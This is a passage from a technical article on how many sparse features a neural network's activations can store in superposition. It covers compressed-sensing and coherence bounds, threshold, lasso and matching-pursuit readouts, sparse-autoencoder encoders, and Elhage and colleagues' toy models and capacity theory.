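These figures assume that *k*, the number of active features, always equals its average. With 397,000 features the average is about 40, but the number varies from token to token. If features switch on independently, roughly one token in 70 has 55 or more active. With 55 active, the expected number of false readings is about 3, compared with 0.08 for a typical token. A network that must stay accurate on tokens with many active features can therefore store fewer features than the averages suggest.

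Elhage and colleagues made the same point about fixed rates using compressed sensing, the theory of recovering mostly-zero vectors from few measurements. Recovery requires a width of at least a constant times *k* log(*N*/*k*), which they note appears to allow exponentially many features. But in their toy models each feature has a fixed probability *p* of being active, so *k* is proportional to *N*. *N*/*k* is then the constant 1/*p*, which limits the number of features to a multiple of the width.

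The compressed-sensing limit is exactly linear in *d*, whereas the cut-off formula is slightly less than linear because it contains ln *N* instead of ln(1/*p*). The compressed-sensing limit applies to any recovery method, including ones much more powerful than a single layer, so it is an upper limit on what a toy model can do, and a weak one if features are very rare. Elhage and colleagues welcomed the linear limit because they hoped to find ways of eliminating superposition, but they noted that it still allows a great deal of superposition when *p* is small.

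**Rates that fall with rank.** Real features are unlikely to be equally common. Suppose instead that the most common feature is always active, the second is active half the time, the third a third of the time, and so on, so that the feature of rank *r* has an activity rate of 1/*r*. Word frequencies in many languages follow roughly this pattern. The average number of active features is then

*k* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*,

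which is close to ln *N* + 0.58. For a million features, *k* is 14.4. For a billion, it is 21.3, only about half as many again. The 999 million extra features are so rare that together they add seven active features to a typical input.

Storing a thousand times as many features raises the width needed for a cut-off at one half from about 1,600 to 3,500, a little more than double. The number of features *N* grows quickly with the width *d*, but less than exponentially, roughly as exp(√(*d*/8)). A width of 4,096 allows about 5 billion features and a width of 8,192 about 60 trillion.

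These totals are sensitive to the size of the rates and to how steeply the rates decline. Doubling every rate, capped at 1, lowers the limit at a width of 4,096 from 5 billion features to about 9 million. If rates fall faster than 1/*r*, for example as 1/*r*^1.5, their sum stays bounded however many features there are, and the growth is exponential again. If they fall more slowly, for example as 1/√*r*, a million features give a *k* of about 2,000, which is far too high for a width of 4,096.

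So whether the number of features can be exponential in the width depends on how quickly feature frequency in the data falls from the most common features to the rarest. Elhage and colleagues list measuring this decline in real models among their open questions.

### Earlier results on sums of random vectors

Researchers knew most of this before anyone applied it to language models. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists and computer scientists have studied vector symbolic architectures, in which each symbol has a random high-dimensional vector and a set of symbols is represented by the sum of their vectors. Symbols correspond to features here, and a one-step threshold readout checks whether a symbol is in the set.

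Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) prove the false-reading bound in this setting in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*. For random vectors with entries of ±1 and a cut-off at one half, the probability that any absent symbol reads as present is at most 2*N* exp(−*d*/(8*k*)). The bound has an extra factor of 2 because they also count large negative readings.

The bound above applies to any one set of *k* symbols chosen without looking at the vectors. Thomas and colleagues distinguish this from a stronger guarantee that covers every possible set of *k* symbols at once, including the set whose vectors interfere most. They obtain the stronger guarantee by requiring a coherence below 1/(2*k*), so that even *k* overlaps with the same sign cannot add up to one half. For random vectors, this needs a width proportional to *k*² ln *N* instead of *k* ln *N*.

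With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the coherence argument guarantees correct readings for every set of up to 4 active features, but a typical set can have 37 and still be read correctly. Better packing could not extend the guarantee to every set of 37, because the coherence would have to be below 1/74, or 0.0135, and the Welch bound rules that out for a million directions at this width.

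Garg and colleagues prove that if a readout must be correct for every set of *k* active features, the width has to grow nearly as fast as *k*², even if the network reads and writes along different directions and adds a bias and a ReLU. The need for extra width is therefore not just a weakness of the coherence argument. Their result is compatible with the limit of *d*/(8 ln *N*) because that limit allows the readout to fail on rare sets.

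Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, studied networks that store a sequence of symbols in a single vector. The network gives each combination of symbol and position its own random direction and adds up the directions for the sequence. To recall the symbol at a position, it computes a reading for every possible symbol there and picks the symbol with the highest. They found that accuracy depends on √(*d*/*k*), where *k* is the number of stored items. This is the strength of an active feature divided by its typical interference, as in the fixed-length case above.

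The number of possible symbols enters only through its logarithm. For an error rate *ε* per item, their simplest approximation is

*d*/*k* = 4 (ln *N* + ln(1/(2*ε*))),

with *N* here standing for the number of symbols, as long as it is large. For a million symbols, a width of 4,096 and an error rate of 1%, the network can store about 57 items. The factor is 4 instead of 8 because the network knows that each position holds exactly one symbol. It can compare the candidates with each other and doesn't need a fixed cut-off. A layer reading ordinary features usually has no such guarantee.

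Frady and colleagues also found in simulations that the choice of random vectors matters little. The same formula predicted accuracy for vectors with entries of ±1, vectors with entries drawn from a bell curve and vectors of complex numbers. Vectors made mostly of zeros did equally well, unless they were so sparse that some had no non-zero entries. When most positions in the sequence are empty, only the number of filled ones matters, which is the analogue of *k* = *pN*. They warn that the formula overestimates accuracy for extremely long sequences, because the network eventually runs out of independent directions for new positions.

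Frady and colleagues also measured capacity in bits, which makes it easier to see what exponential growth in *N* amounts to. Naming one feature out of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, so a list of *k* active features contains at most *k* log₂ *N* bits. If *k* is at its limit of *d*/(8 ln *N*), this comes to

*d*/(8 ln 2) ≈ 0.18*d*.

The maximum information the vector can hold does not depend on *N*, the number of features in the list. At a width of 4,096, it is about 740 bits, whether the vector represents 10 active features from a list of 2 × 10²² or 50 from a list of 28,000. Each active feature carries more information when the list is longer, but fewer can be active at once.

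In 1993, Tony Plate estimated that networks that store sequences have a capacity of at least 0.16 bits per dimension. Frady and colleagues found a maximum of about 0.4 bits per dimension with an alphabet of 27 symbols and over 0.5 with very large alphabets. Networks reach these maxima when they store too many items for nearly perfect recall, because the extra items add more information than the errors remove.

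Features read with a cut-off also convey more information when some errors are allowed. When a network stores a million features in 4,096 dimensions and 37 are active, the readings convey about 600 bits with almost no errors. With 100 active features and a cut-off of 0.7, the network misses about three of them and wrongly reports about four others, but the readings convey about 1,400 bits. Requiring every reading to be correct therefore leaves more than half of the available information unused.

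## What does a nonlinear readout change?

Every count in the previous section relied on a cut-off, which is a nonlinear operation. Without one, a readout of a million features from 4,096 dimensions explains less than 1% of their variance, no matter how rare the features are. More elaborate nonlinear readouts tolerate several times as many active features as a cut-off does, but it is less clear that a network can carry them out.

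### The limit on linear readouts

A linear readout estimates each feature as a weighted sum of the *d* entries of the activation vector, plus a constant. If the *N* features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the readout can account for at most *d* features' worth of variance, as measured by squared error.

To see why, we can treat the *N* true values as one point in *N*-dimensional space and the *N* estimates as another. All the estimates depend on the same *d* numbers, so their point can move in only *d* independent directions. The point for the true values varies equally in all *N* directions, because the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The estimates cannot match it in the remaining *N* − *d* directions, so all the variance there becomes error. Shi and colleagues derive the same limit from the rank of the table of readings.

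The best linear readout therefore explains a fraction *d*/*N* of the variance, which is 0.41% for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. The proof does not depend on the activity rate or the encoder, so the limit holds however sparse the features are and however earlier layers arrange the activation vector.

A cut-off does far better than a linear readout on the same dot products. With random directions and 37 features active at strength 1, a cut-off at one half makes about 0.07 errors per input. The features' total variance is about 37, so the cut-off explains about 99.8% of that variance.

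The linear readout does badly because squared error adds up small mistakes on a million absent features. The readout gives about 0.095 for each absent feature instead of zero. Squared, that is only 0.009, but over a million features it adds up to 9,000, against a total variance of 37. Making the features rarer does not help, because the variances of the interference and the features both shrink in proportion to *k*. A cut-off sets nearly all the small mistakes to zero.

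Shi and colleagues give an example with two features stored in a single number. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. One ReLU applied to the number recovers the first feature, and another applied to its negative recovers the second. They fail only when both features are on and cancel. If each feature is independently on 1% of the time, the ReLUs explain 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains 50%, and would still explain 50% if each feature were on one time in a million.

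If some features vary more than others, a linear readout can do better by concentrating on the ones that vary most. Suppose activity rates fall as 1/*r*, as in one of the previous section's examples. Giving the 4,096 most variable features an axis each and dropping the rest then captures about 57% of the total variance of a million features. Correlations between features also help, because the true values then vary mainly in a few directions.

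The limit matters for linear probes, which researchers fit to activations to test whether a network represents a property. Shi and colleagues point out that a probe may explain very little of a feature's variance even when a nonlinear readout could recover the feature almost perfectly. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent. A probe that only has to classify inputs is not subject to the limit, because classification applies a nonlinear cut-off to the probe's output.

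### How a bias and a ReLU remove interference

A ReLU neuron with a negative bias performs the one-step threshold readout. With 37 active features in 4,096 dimensions, an absent feature typically reads between −0.1 and 0.1. A bias of −0.5 shifts this range to between −0.6 and −0.4, so the ReLU outputs zero. A feature active at strength 1 typically reads between 0.9 and 1.1, which the bias lowers to between 0.4 and 0.6. Later weights can double this output, bringing it back to around 1.

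The doubling also raises the interference left on the active features from about 0.095 to 0.19. If a feature is only ever on or off, a second neuron can remove this error. Subtracting five times the output of a neuron with bias −0.6 from five times the output of a neuron with bias −0.4 gives exactly 0 for any reading below 0.4 and exactly 1 for any reading above 0.6.

Graded features have no such remedy. The table shows the output for different true strengths, without interference. The last column is for a JumpReLU, an activation function that leaves a reading unchanged if it exceeds the cut-off and otherwise outputs zero.

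| True strength | ReLU with bias −0.5, doubled | JumpReLU with cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU exaggerates differences in strength, so its output for a feature at 0.6 is a fifth of its output for a feature at 1. The JumpReLU avoids this distortion, but it leaves all the interference in the readings it passes on, and like the ReLU, it outputs zero for weak features.

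Lowering the cut-off to detect weak features also lets through absent ones. Suppose one feature is on at strength 0.3 alongside 36 at strength 1. A cut-off at 0.3 would detect the weak feature only about half the time and would also let through about 700 absent features on a typical input. No bias can separate the weak feature from the absent ones here, because its readout is about as large as the interference on hundreds of them.

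### Reading directions that almost coincide

If only one feature is ever active, two dimensions are enough for any number of features. The features don't need the nearly perpendicular directions that the packing argument assumes, because a cut-off on the readout can tell them apart. When *N* directions are spaced evenly around a circle and one feature is active at strength 1, the readout is 1 for that feature, cos(2π/*N*) for its two neighbours and less for all the others. Since cos(2π/*N*) is below 1 however large *N* is, a cut-off between the two values identifies the active feature.

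The difficulty is that the margin for error is small. With 1,000 features, the neighbours read 0.99998 when the active feature reads 1, so a cut-off halfway between them works only if errors stay below 0.00001. The gap is roughly 20/*N*², so doubling the number of features divides it by four. The feature's strength also has to be almost exactly 1, because a feature active at strength 0.9999 would fall below the cut-off.

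The scheme fails when two features are active. If the first and third features are on, their sum is almost 2 long and points at the second feature, which lies between them. Every feature within 60 degrees of that direction reads above the cut-off, so 333 features appear to be present instead of two. Two active features directly opposite each other on the circle cancel, so each of the 500 such pairs produces the same vector as no active features.

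For all the other pairs, the cut-off fails even though the vector still determines which two features are active. The direction of the sum lies halfway between the two features, and its length gives the angle between them. With perfect precision, a readout that used both the direction and the length could recover about 499,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs.

### Any number of features in 2*k* + 1 dimensions

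The circle generalises to more features active at once if the network can choose the activation vector freely for each set of features, instead of adding up one fixed direction per feature. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2023) studies classifiers that assign several labels to one input, such as diagnostic codes to a clinical note. The last layer computes a dot product for each label and assigns the labels whose dot products are positive. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez prove that such a layer needs no more than 2*k* + 1 dimensions to produce every set of up to *k* labels, regardless of the total number of labels.

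Their layer uses waves. Each label has its own angle *t* on a circle, and the weights for that label are

1, cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t*, …, cos *kt*, sin *kt*.

An activation vector supplies one coefficient for each of these 2*k* + 1 terms. The coefficients define a wave around the circle, and the reading for a label is the height of the wave at its angle. The wave should therefore be positive at the active labels and negative at all the others. If the active labels are at angles *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ, one wave that does this is

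*c* − (1 − cos(*t* − *a*₁)) × … × (1 − cos(*t* − *a*ₖ)).

Each bracket is zero at one active label and positive everywhere else, so the product is zero at every active label and positive at the rest. If *c* is positive and smaller than the product at every inactive label, the whole expression has the right sign everywhere. Multiplying out *k* brackets produces no frequency above *k*, so 2*k* + 1 coefficients are enough. With *k* = 1, this is the circle again, with the cut-off as a third dimension.

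By this count, 75 dimensions are enough for 37 active features, whether there are a million features in total or a billion. But the margins are even smaller than on the circle. With 1,000 labels, of which the first and third are active, the product at the second label is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and *c* must be even smaller. Grivas and colleagues found that with many labels, the regions for some sets of three or more active labels were too small for their solver to detect at a precision of 10⁻⁸. Adding 16 dimensions with random weights made the regions much larger.

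Ordinary trained layers have no such guarantee. In a clinical dataset with 8,921 codes and up to 80 codes per note, Grivas and colleagues found a real combination of seven codes that a trained layer with 50 dimensions could not output for any activation vector. Layers with more than 200 dimensions could output every combination in the test set.

This scheme assumes that the activation vector can be chosen freely, which is a strong assumption for a residual stream. The vector for "first and third label" is not the sum of the vectors for "first label" and "third label", so what one part of a network must write for its feature depends on what all the other parts have written. If layers add features to the stream separately, they can't use this scheme and don't get its small width.

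### Subtracting the features already found

When the activation vector is the usual sum of feature directions, a readout can still improve on the cut-off by using its estimate of one feature to correct its readings of the others. The simplest method is matching pursuit, which finds the feature with the highest reading, subtracts that feature's contribution from the activation vector and repeats both steps on the remainder.

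Matching pursuit helps most when the active features differ widely in strength. Suppose a million features share 4,096 dimensions, with one active at strength 10 and 36 others at strength 1. The typical interference on an absent feature is then 0.18, so a cut-off of 0.5 wrongly marks about 3,000 absent features as active. The strong feature is easy to find because its reading is about 10. Once matching pursuit has subtracted it, the typical interference falls to 0.094 and the expected number of these errors falls to about 0.05.

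Another method, ℓ1 minimisation, reads all the features together. Many combinations of strengths can add up to the same activation vector, and ℓ1 minimisation selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute strengths. In the triangle from the first section, the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the vector unchanged. If strengths cannot be negative, the smallest total comes from lowering all three equally until one reaches zero. The better readout for the triangle did this by subtracting the smallest dot product.

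The lasso is a version of ℓ1 minimisation for noisy vectors that allows a small mismatch with the activation vector. It minimises the squared mismatch plus a penalty proportional to the total strength of the features. Like a negative bias, the penalty lowers the estimates of features that are present.

### How many active features can each readout handle?

The table compares the methods for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

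| Readout | Active features *k* | Which active sets | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, random directions | 4 | every set | strengths of 1 |
| Cut-off, lowest conceivable coherence | 32 | every set | strengths of 1 |
| Cut-off, random directions | 37 | almost every set | strengths of 1 |
| Lasso, random directions | 143 | almost every set | strengths well above the noise |
| ℓ1 minimisation, random directions | about 370 | almost every set | no noise |
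| Exhaustive search, random directions | 2,048 | every set | no noise, unlimited computation |

The first three rows use the same one-step readout but differ in what they guarantee. The first row applies the previous section's coherence argument to random directions, and the second applies it to the lowest coherence the Welch bound permits, 0.0156. The third row allows rare failures, and the best cut-off would raise its value to about 62.

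For the lasso, Wainwright, in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, proves that with random directions the required width is

*d* = 2*k* ln(*N* − *k*) + *k* + 1.

In large problems, the lasso almost always finds exactly the right set of features if the width is a fixed percentage above this value, and almost always fails if it is a fixed percentage below. The main term has a factor of 2, compared with 8 in the formula for a cut-off at one half. The best cut-off can also approach a factor of 2, but only if all active features have the same known strength, which the lasso does not require. *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) extends the threshold to random directions in which most entries are zero, so each feature doesn't have to affect every entry of the activation vector.

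Without noise, ℓ1 minimisation recovers both the set of active features and their exact strengths. The mathematicians David Donoho and Jared Tanner worked out how many active features it can recover when the directions are random. If *N* is much larger than *d*, the required width is close to 2*k* ln(*N*/*d*), which allows about 370 active features. Most of the improvement over the lasso comes from the logarithm, which is ln 244 here instead of ln 1,000,000.

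The last row shows how much capacity the other methods leave unused. Any 4,096 random directions in 4,096 dimensions are linearly independent, so two different sets of up to 2,048 features can never add up to the same vector. In principle, one could try every set until one fitted, but there are about 10¹⁷⁹ sets of just 37 features, and tiny errors in the vector would make many wrong sets fit almost as well as the right one. Like the 2*k* + 1 result, the limit of 2,048 does not depend on *N*, because it assumes perfect precision.

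### Linear decoding of every active set

The table gives numbers for one width. Garg and colleagues ask how the width has to grow if a readout must work for every set of *k* active features. With a linear readout, a width proportional to *k*² log *N* is enough, and the width cannot be smaller than a constant times

(*k*²/log *k*) log(*N*/*k*).

With ℓ1 minimisation, a width of a constant times *k* log(*N*/*k*) is enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the required width for ℓ1 minimisation and nearly quadruples it for a linear readout.

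Garg and colleagues prove the linear limit by finding an active set that makes the readout fail. They start with a table of how much each feature contributes to each reading, scaled so that every feature contributes 1 to its own. The table has rank at most *d*, and by a theorem of Alon's, a table with low rank and ones on its diagonal must have a large entry somewhere else. They apply this theorem to every group of *N*/(4*k* + 1) features and show that, if the width is too small, each group contains two features that interfere by more than *ε*/*k*, where *ε* is the error the readout may make.

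Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then shows that enough pairs interfere for at least one feature to receive interference above *ε*/*k* from 2*k* others. At least *k* of these push its reading in the same direction, so when those *k* are the active features, their total interference exceeds *ε*.

Adding a bias and a ReLU hardly changes this result, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two readings. If a feature's reading is higher on some input where the feature is absent than on another where it is present, no bias can separate the two cases. This holds even for features that are only on or off.

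*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a million features, of which 100 are active. It puts the required width at about 920 for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery, with a typical width of 4,096 between them. These figures show the difference in growth but not the actual sizes, because the unknown constants in both formulas are set to 1. If the readout only has to work for almost every set of active features, the formulas with known constants give about 1,300 for ℓ1 minimisation and 11,000 for a cut-off at one half. These widths differ by a factor of about eight, and 4,096 still lies between them.

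### Which readouts can a transformer carry out?

One layer of neurons in a transformer can carry out the one-step threshold readout, but it cannot subtract one feature and then read the others again.

The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder is also a one-step readout, so experiments on these encoders test what one step can achieve. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) compares them with slower methods that solve a new optimisation problem for each input. Using one fast, learned rule for all inputs instead is called amortisation, and the accuracy lost by doing so is the amortisation gap.

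O'Neill and colleagues prove that the gap cannot be zero if two or more features can be active together. Suppose feature 2 adds interference to the readout of feature 1. When only feature 2 is on, that interference must be zero or negative, or the ReLU would output it. When both are on, the readout of feature 1 must still equal its full strength, so the interference must be exactly zero. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so a perfect encoder would need to have no interference, which is impossible with more features than dimensions.

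The theorem only concerns whether a single step can recover the exact strength of every feature for every possible active set. As O'Neill and colleagues explain, it doesn't conflict with earlier proofs that one-step encoders usually find the right features when active sets are random. A cut-off that identifies 37 active features almost every time still has an amortisation gap by their definition.

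They also compared the two kinds of encoder on artificial data with 16 features, three of them active, in eight dimensions. The correlation with the true feature strengths was about 0.1 higher for an encoder with an extra hidden layer than for a one-step encoder, and the advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. They then trained both kinds on activations from the smallest GPT-2. The encoder with the hidden layer reconstructed the activations slightly better while using fewer features at a time, 31 instead of 36. Its features were also easier to explain. When one language model described each feature and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active, the median score was 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the one-step encoder.

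Later work suggests that the directions a sparse autoencoder learns are often a bigger problem than its encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the directions that an autoencoder had learned on artificial data and replaced its encoder with FISTA, an iterative method for solving the lasso, but this did not close the gap in recovering the true features. When they gave FISTA the true directions, it recovered the features almost perfectly at every size they tried. They conclude that the autoencoder had learned the wrong directions and that no readout could make up for this.

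By contrast, Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a better readout did help with fixed directions. The readout was orthogonal matching pursuit, which re-estimates the strengths of all the features found so far each time it adds a new one. On activations from Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, it recovered much of the accuracy that the one-step encoder had lost, though it was far slower. The two findings are compatible because Mendoza-Smith measured something different, namely how well the features rebuild the activation vector. A readout can rebuild the vector more accurately even when the directions do not match the true features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews several such comparisons and finds that the benefit of iteration depends on the task.

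The distribution of feature strengths also matters. Vompa trained autoencoders with different encoders on activations from the language model Qwen3-4B and the image model CLIP, allowing 32 active features. On CLIP, two iterative methods raised the share of variance explained from 70% to about 76%. On Qwen3-4B, Vompa put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measured the increase in its prediction loss. The loss rose by 0.100 with a one-step encoder, 0.041 with matching pursuit, and 0.132 with 16 rounds of a method that corrects all the strengths at once. Vompa's explanation is that a few features in Qwen3-4B are extremely strong, so it helps to subtract them first.

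These experiments concern the tools researchers use to read activations, not how the model itself reads them. If a better readout finds more features in a vector, the vector contains that information, but later layers may not use it. Some researchers therefore prefer one-step encoders, because a more powerful encoder might find features that the model itself cannot read. O'Neill and colleagues consider that limit too restrictive, since activations are the product of many layers of computation.

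A stack of layers could in principle recover features in more than one step. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so it can subtract a feature by adding the negative of that feature's direction. One layer could detect strong features and remove them, and the next could read weaker ones from what remained. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024) proves that transformers can run a learned version of an iterative lasso solver. However, the recovery problem in that work is the model's input, so the proof does not show that language models use such a method on their own features. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

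Iteration would also take a lot of computation inside a network. A full round of ℓ1 minimisation over a million features needs a million readings, while a layer makes only as many readings as it has neurons, which is often a few times its width. Garg and colleagues leave open how many features a two-layer readout could handle. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes theoretical constructions that need less computation and clean up interference between steps. Hänni and colleagues alternate between layers that compute and layers that correct errors, and Adler and Shavit apply a cut-off after each stage.

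## Which features does a trained network keep?

The limits described so far apply to any network, however it got its weights. But training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, not to store as many features as possible, so whether a network keeps a feature depends on how much the feature lowers the loss and how much its interference raises it. Experiments with small networks trained on artificial data show which features are kept, because the researchers know exactly which features the data contains.

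### The toy model

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues built the model that most later work on this question uses. Its input *x* is a list of *N* numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero most of the time and, with probability *p*, takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a vector *h* with only *d* entries and then tries to rebuild it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

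Column *i* of the matrix *W*, written *W*ᵢ, is the direction of feature *i*. The network also reads the feature along *W*ᵢ, with the bias *b* as the cut-off. This is the one-step threshold readout again, except that training now chooses the directions and their lengths. The network has stored feature *i* if the length of *W*ᵢ is near 1, and dropped it if the length is near 0.

The loss is the squared error, with each feature's error multiplied by an importance *I*ᵢ:

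*L* = average of Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)².

Importance stands for how much a feature would help with a real task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to an image classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart.

Without the ReLU, a network with *d* dimensions keeps the *d* most important features, gives each its own dimension and drops the rest, however often the features are active. With the ReLU, the number of features it keeps depends on how rarely they are active. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was active 20% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

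Larger versions, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20, behaved the same way. As features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions before the most important ones did.

### When does sharing a dimension pay?

The smallest case, two features in one dimension, is simple enough to work out by hand. The network can store only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, as in the previous section's example. Storing both causes errors only when both features are active. Each reading is then too low by the smaller of the two strengths, and the square of that error averages 1/6.

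Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance *I*. Both are active with probability *p*², so the expected loss from sharing is

*p*²(1 + *I*)/6.

If the network drops the second feature, its best guess is the feature's average value, and the loss is

*I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4).

For equally important features, sharing gives the lower loss whenever *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. For unequal ones, the less important feature survives only if the difference in importance is not too large:

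| Activity rate *p* | Sharing wins if *I* is between |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 and 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.06 and 17.5 |
| 1% | 0.005 and 198 |

Elhage and colleagues compared a calculation of this kind with trained networks. They varied *I* from 0.1 to 10 and *p* from 100% to 1%, and trained ten networks for each combination. The trained networks fell into the same three regions, in which the second feature was ignored, shared the dimension or had it to itself. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change because the best weights jump from one option to another at the boundaries. They found similar regions for three features in two dimensions.

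Rarity matters so much because storing an extra feature lowers the loss in proportion to *p*, the probability that a feature is active, while a clash between two features raises it in proportion to *p*². Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) use this in *Emergent phases of superposition* to show that some superposition always lowers the loss when features are independent, equally common and rare. A network that stores *d* features at right angles can lower its loss by adding one more feature opposite an existing one.

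### Four hundred features in thirty dimensions

Elhage and colleagues tested how many features a network would store by giving 400 equally important features to networks with 30 dimensions and varying the activity rate. The squared length of each column of *W* is close to 1 if the feature is stored and close to 0 if it isn't, so they added up these squared lengths to estimate the number of stored features. Dividing 30 by this total gives the number of dimensions per stored feature.

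The number of dimensions per feature fell unevenly as the features became rarer. It stayed close to 1 for a while, and then close to 1/2 over a wide range of activity rates. At 1/2, the network had arranged its features in opposite pairs, so 30 dimensions held 60 features.

Elhage and colleagues then calculated a separate share for each feature. The shares clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape:

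| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature | Features in 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 40 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 45 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 60 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 75 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 80 |

The last column shows how many features would fit if the whole network used one shape. The networks often combined several shapes, each in a subspace at right angles to the others, so features in different shapes did not interfere.

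These totals are a small multiple of the width. Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of stored features, and that adding more features to the data did not change the number stored once *N* was much larger than *d*. This linear growth is expected at a fixed activity rate, and is much slower than the exponential growth in the packing argument.

The arrangements are also very different from those the packing argument counts. Two opposite directions have an overlap of −1, so a set of opposite pairs has a coherence of 1, the worst possible value. Yet the same set minimizes the sum of squared overlaps between different features, which must be at least 60 for 60 features in 30 dimensions. Each feature overlaps only with its opposite, and the overlap is negative, so the ReLU removes the interference unless both features are active. The packing argument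 rules out this arrangement because it treats overlaps of −1 and 1 as equally harmful.

Small differences between features can decide which ones the network keeps. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, and then changed how often one of them was active. The other four moved away from it when it became more common and closer to it when it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement switched from a pentagon to two opposite pairs, and the rare feature no longer had a direction.

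During training, networks often got stuck in suboptimal arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. They also thought the neat shapes were probably in part a peculiarity of the toy model. Both points are reasons not to apply the fractions in the table to a language model, which is trained once, on features whose frequencies vary widely.

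### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned the idea of a feature's share into a general theory. They define the capacity of feature *i* as

*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ·*W*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ(*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has a capacity of 0. In the triangle, every direction has length 1 and overlaps by −0.5 with two others, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3.

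The capacities of all the features add up to at most *d*. To prove this, let *F* be the *d*-by-*d* matrix Σⱼ*W*ⱼ*W*ⱼᵀ. The denominator of *C*ᵢ is then *W*ᵢᵀ*FW*ᵢ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives *C*ᵢ ≤ *W*ᵢᵀ*F*⁻¹*W*ᵢ. Summed over all features, the right-hand side is the trace of *F*⁻¹*F*, which is *d*. (If the directions do not span the whole space, the same argument gives a smaller total.)

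This budget limits the average capacity per feature but not the number of features. A million features in 4,096 dimensions can have an average capacity of at most 0.0041. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, *C*ᵢ is the squared correlation between a feature and its dot-product reading, so this is the same as the previous section's 0.41% limit on linear readouts. A readout that applies a cut-off can far exceed that limit.

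The budget does explain how training divides the dimensions. Suppose two features each have a capacity between 0 and 1, and a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for the first than for the second. Moving some capacity from the second to the first would then lower the total loss. At the minimum no such move can help, so extra capacity must reduce the loss at the same rate for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity reduces the loss faster than this common rate all the way up to 1, and it gets nothing if even the first bit of capacity reduces the loss more slowly.

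Sharing also requires diminishing returns from capacity. If each increase in a feature's capacity reduced the loss by more than the previous one, the loss would be lowest with every feature's capacity at either 0 or 1.

Scherlis and colleagues worked out the exact shares for a model that has to compute Σ*v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ², a weighted sum of squared features, with only *d* squaring neurons. Here *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss, for the best bias, is

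(κ − 1) Σᵢ(|*W*ᵢ|² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σ(*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over ordered pairs of different features. The number κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature. It is 3 for a bell curve and larger for heavy-tailed features, which are usually near zero and occasionally very strong. The first term is the error from giving features the wrong weight, and the second is interference. A larger κ makes the first term matter more, so the network gains by accepting some interference in order to represent more features.

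The best capacities are

*C*ᵢ = ((κ − 1)*v*ᵢ/λ − 2) / (κ − 3),

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The number λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to *d*. If κ is 3 or less, the formula does not apply, and the *d* most important features get a dimension each.

If a feature's value is spread evenly between −*a* and *a* when active, κ is 1.8/*p*, so sharing requires an activity rate *p* below 60%. The table gives the shares for four such features in two dimensions.

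| Importance *v*ᵢ | Always active (κ = 1.8) | Active 10% of the time (κ = 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

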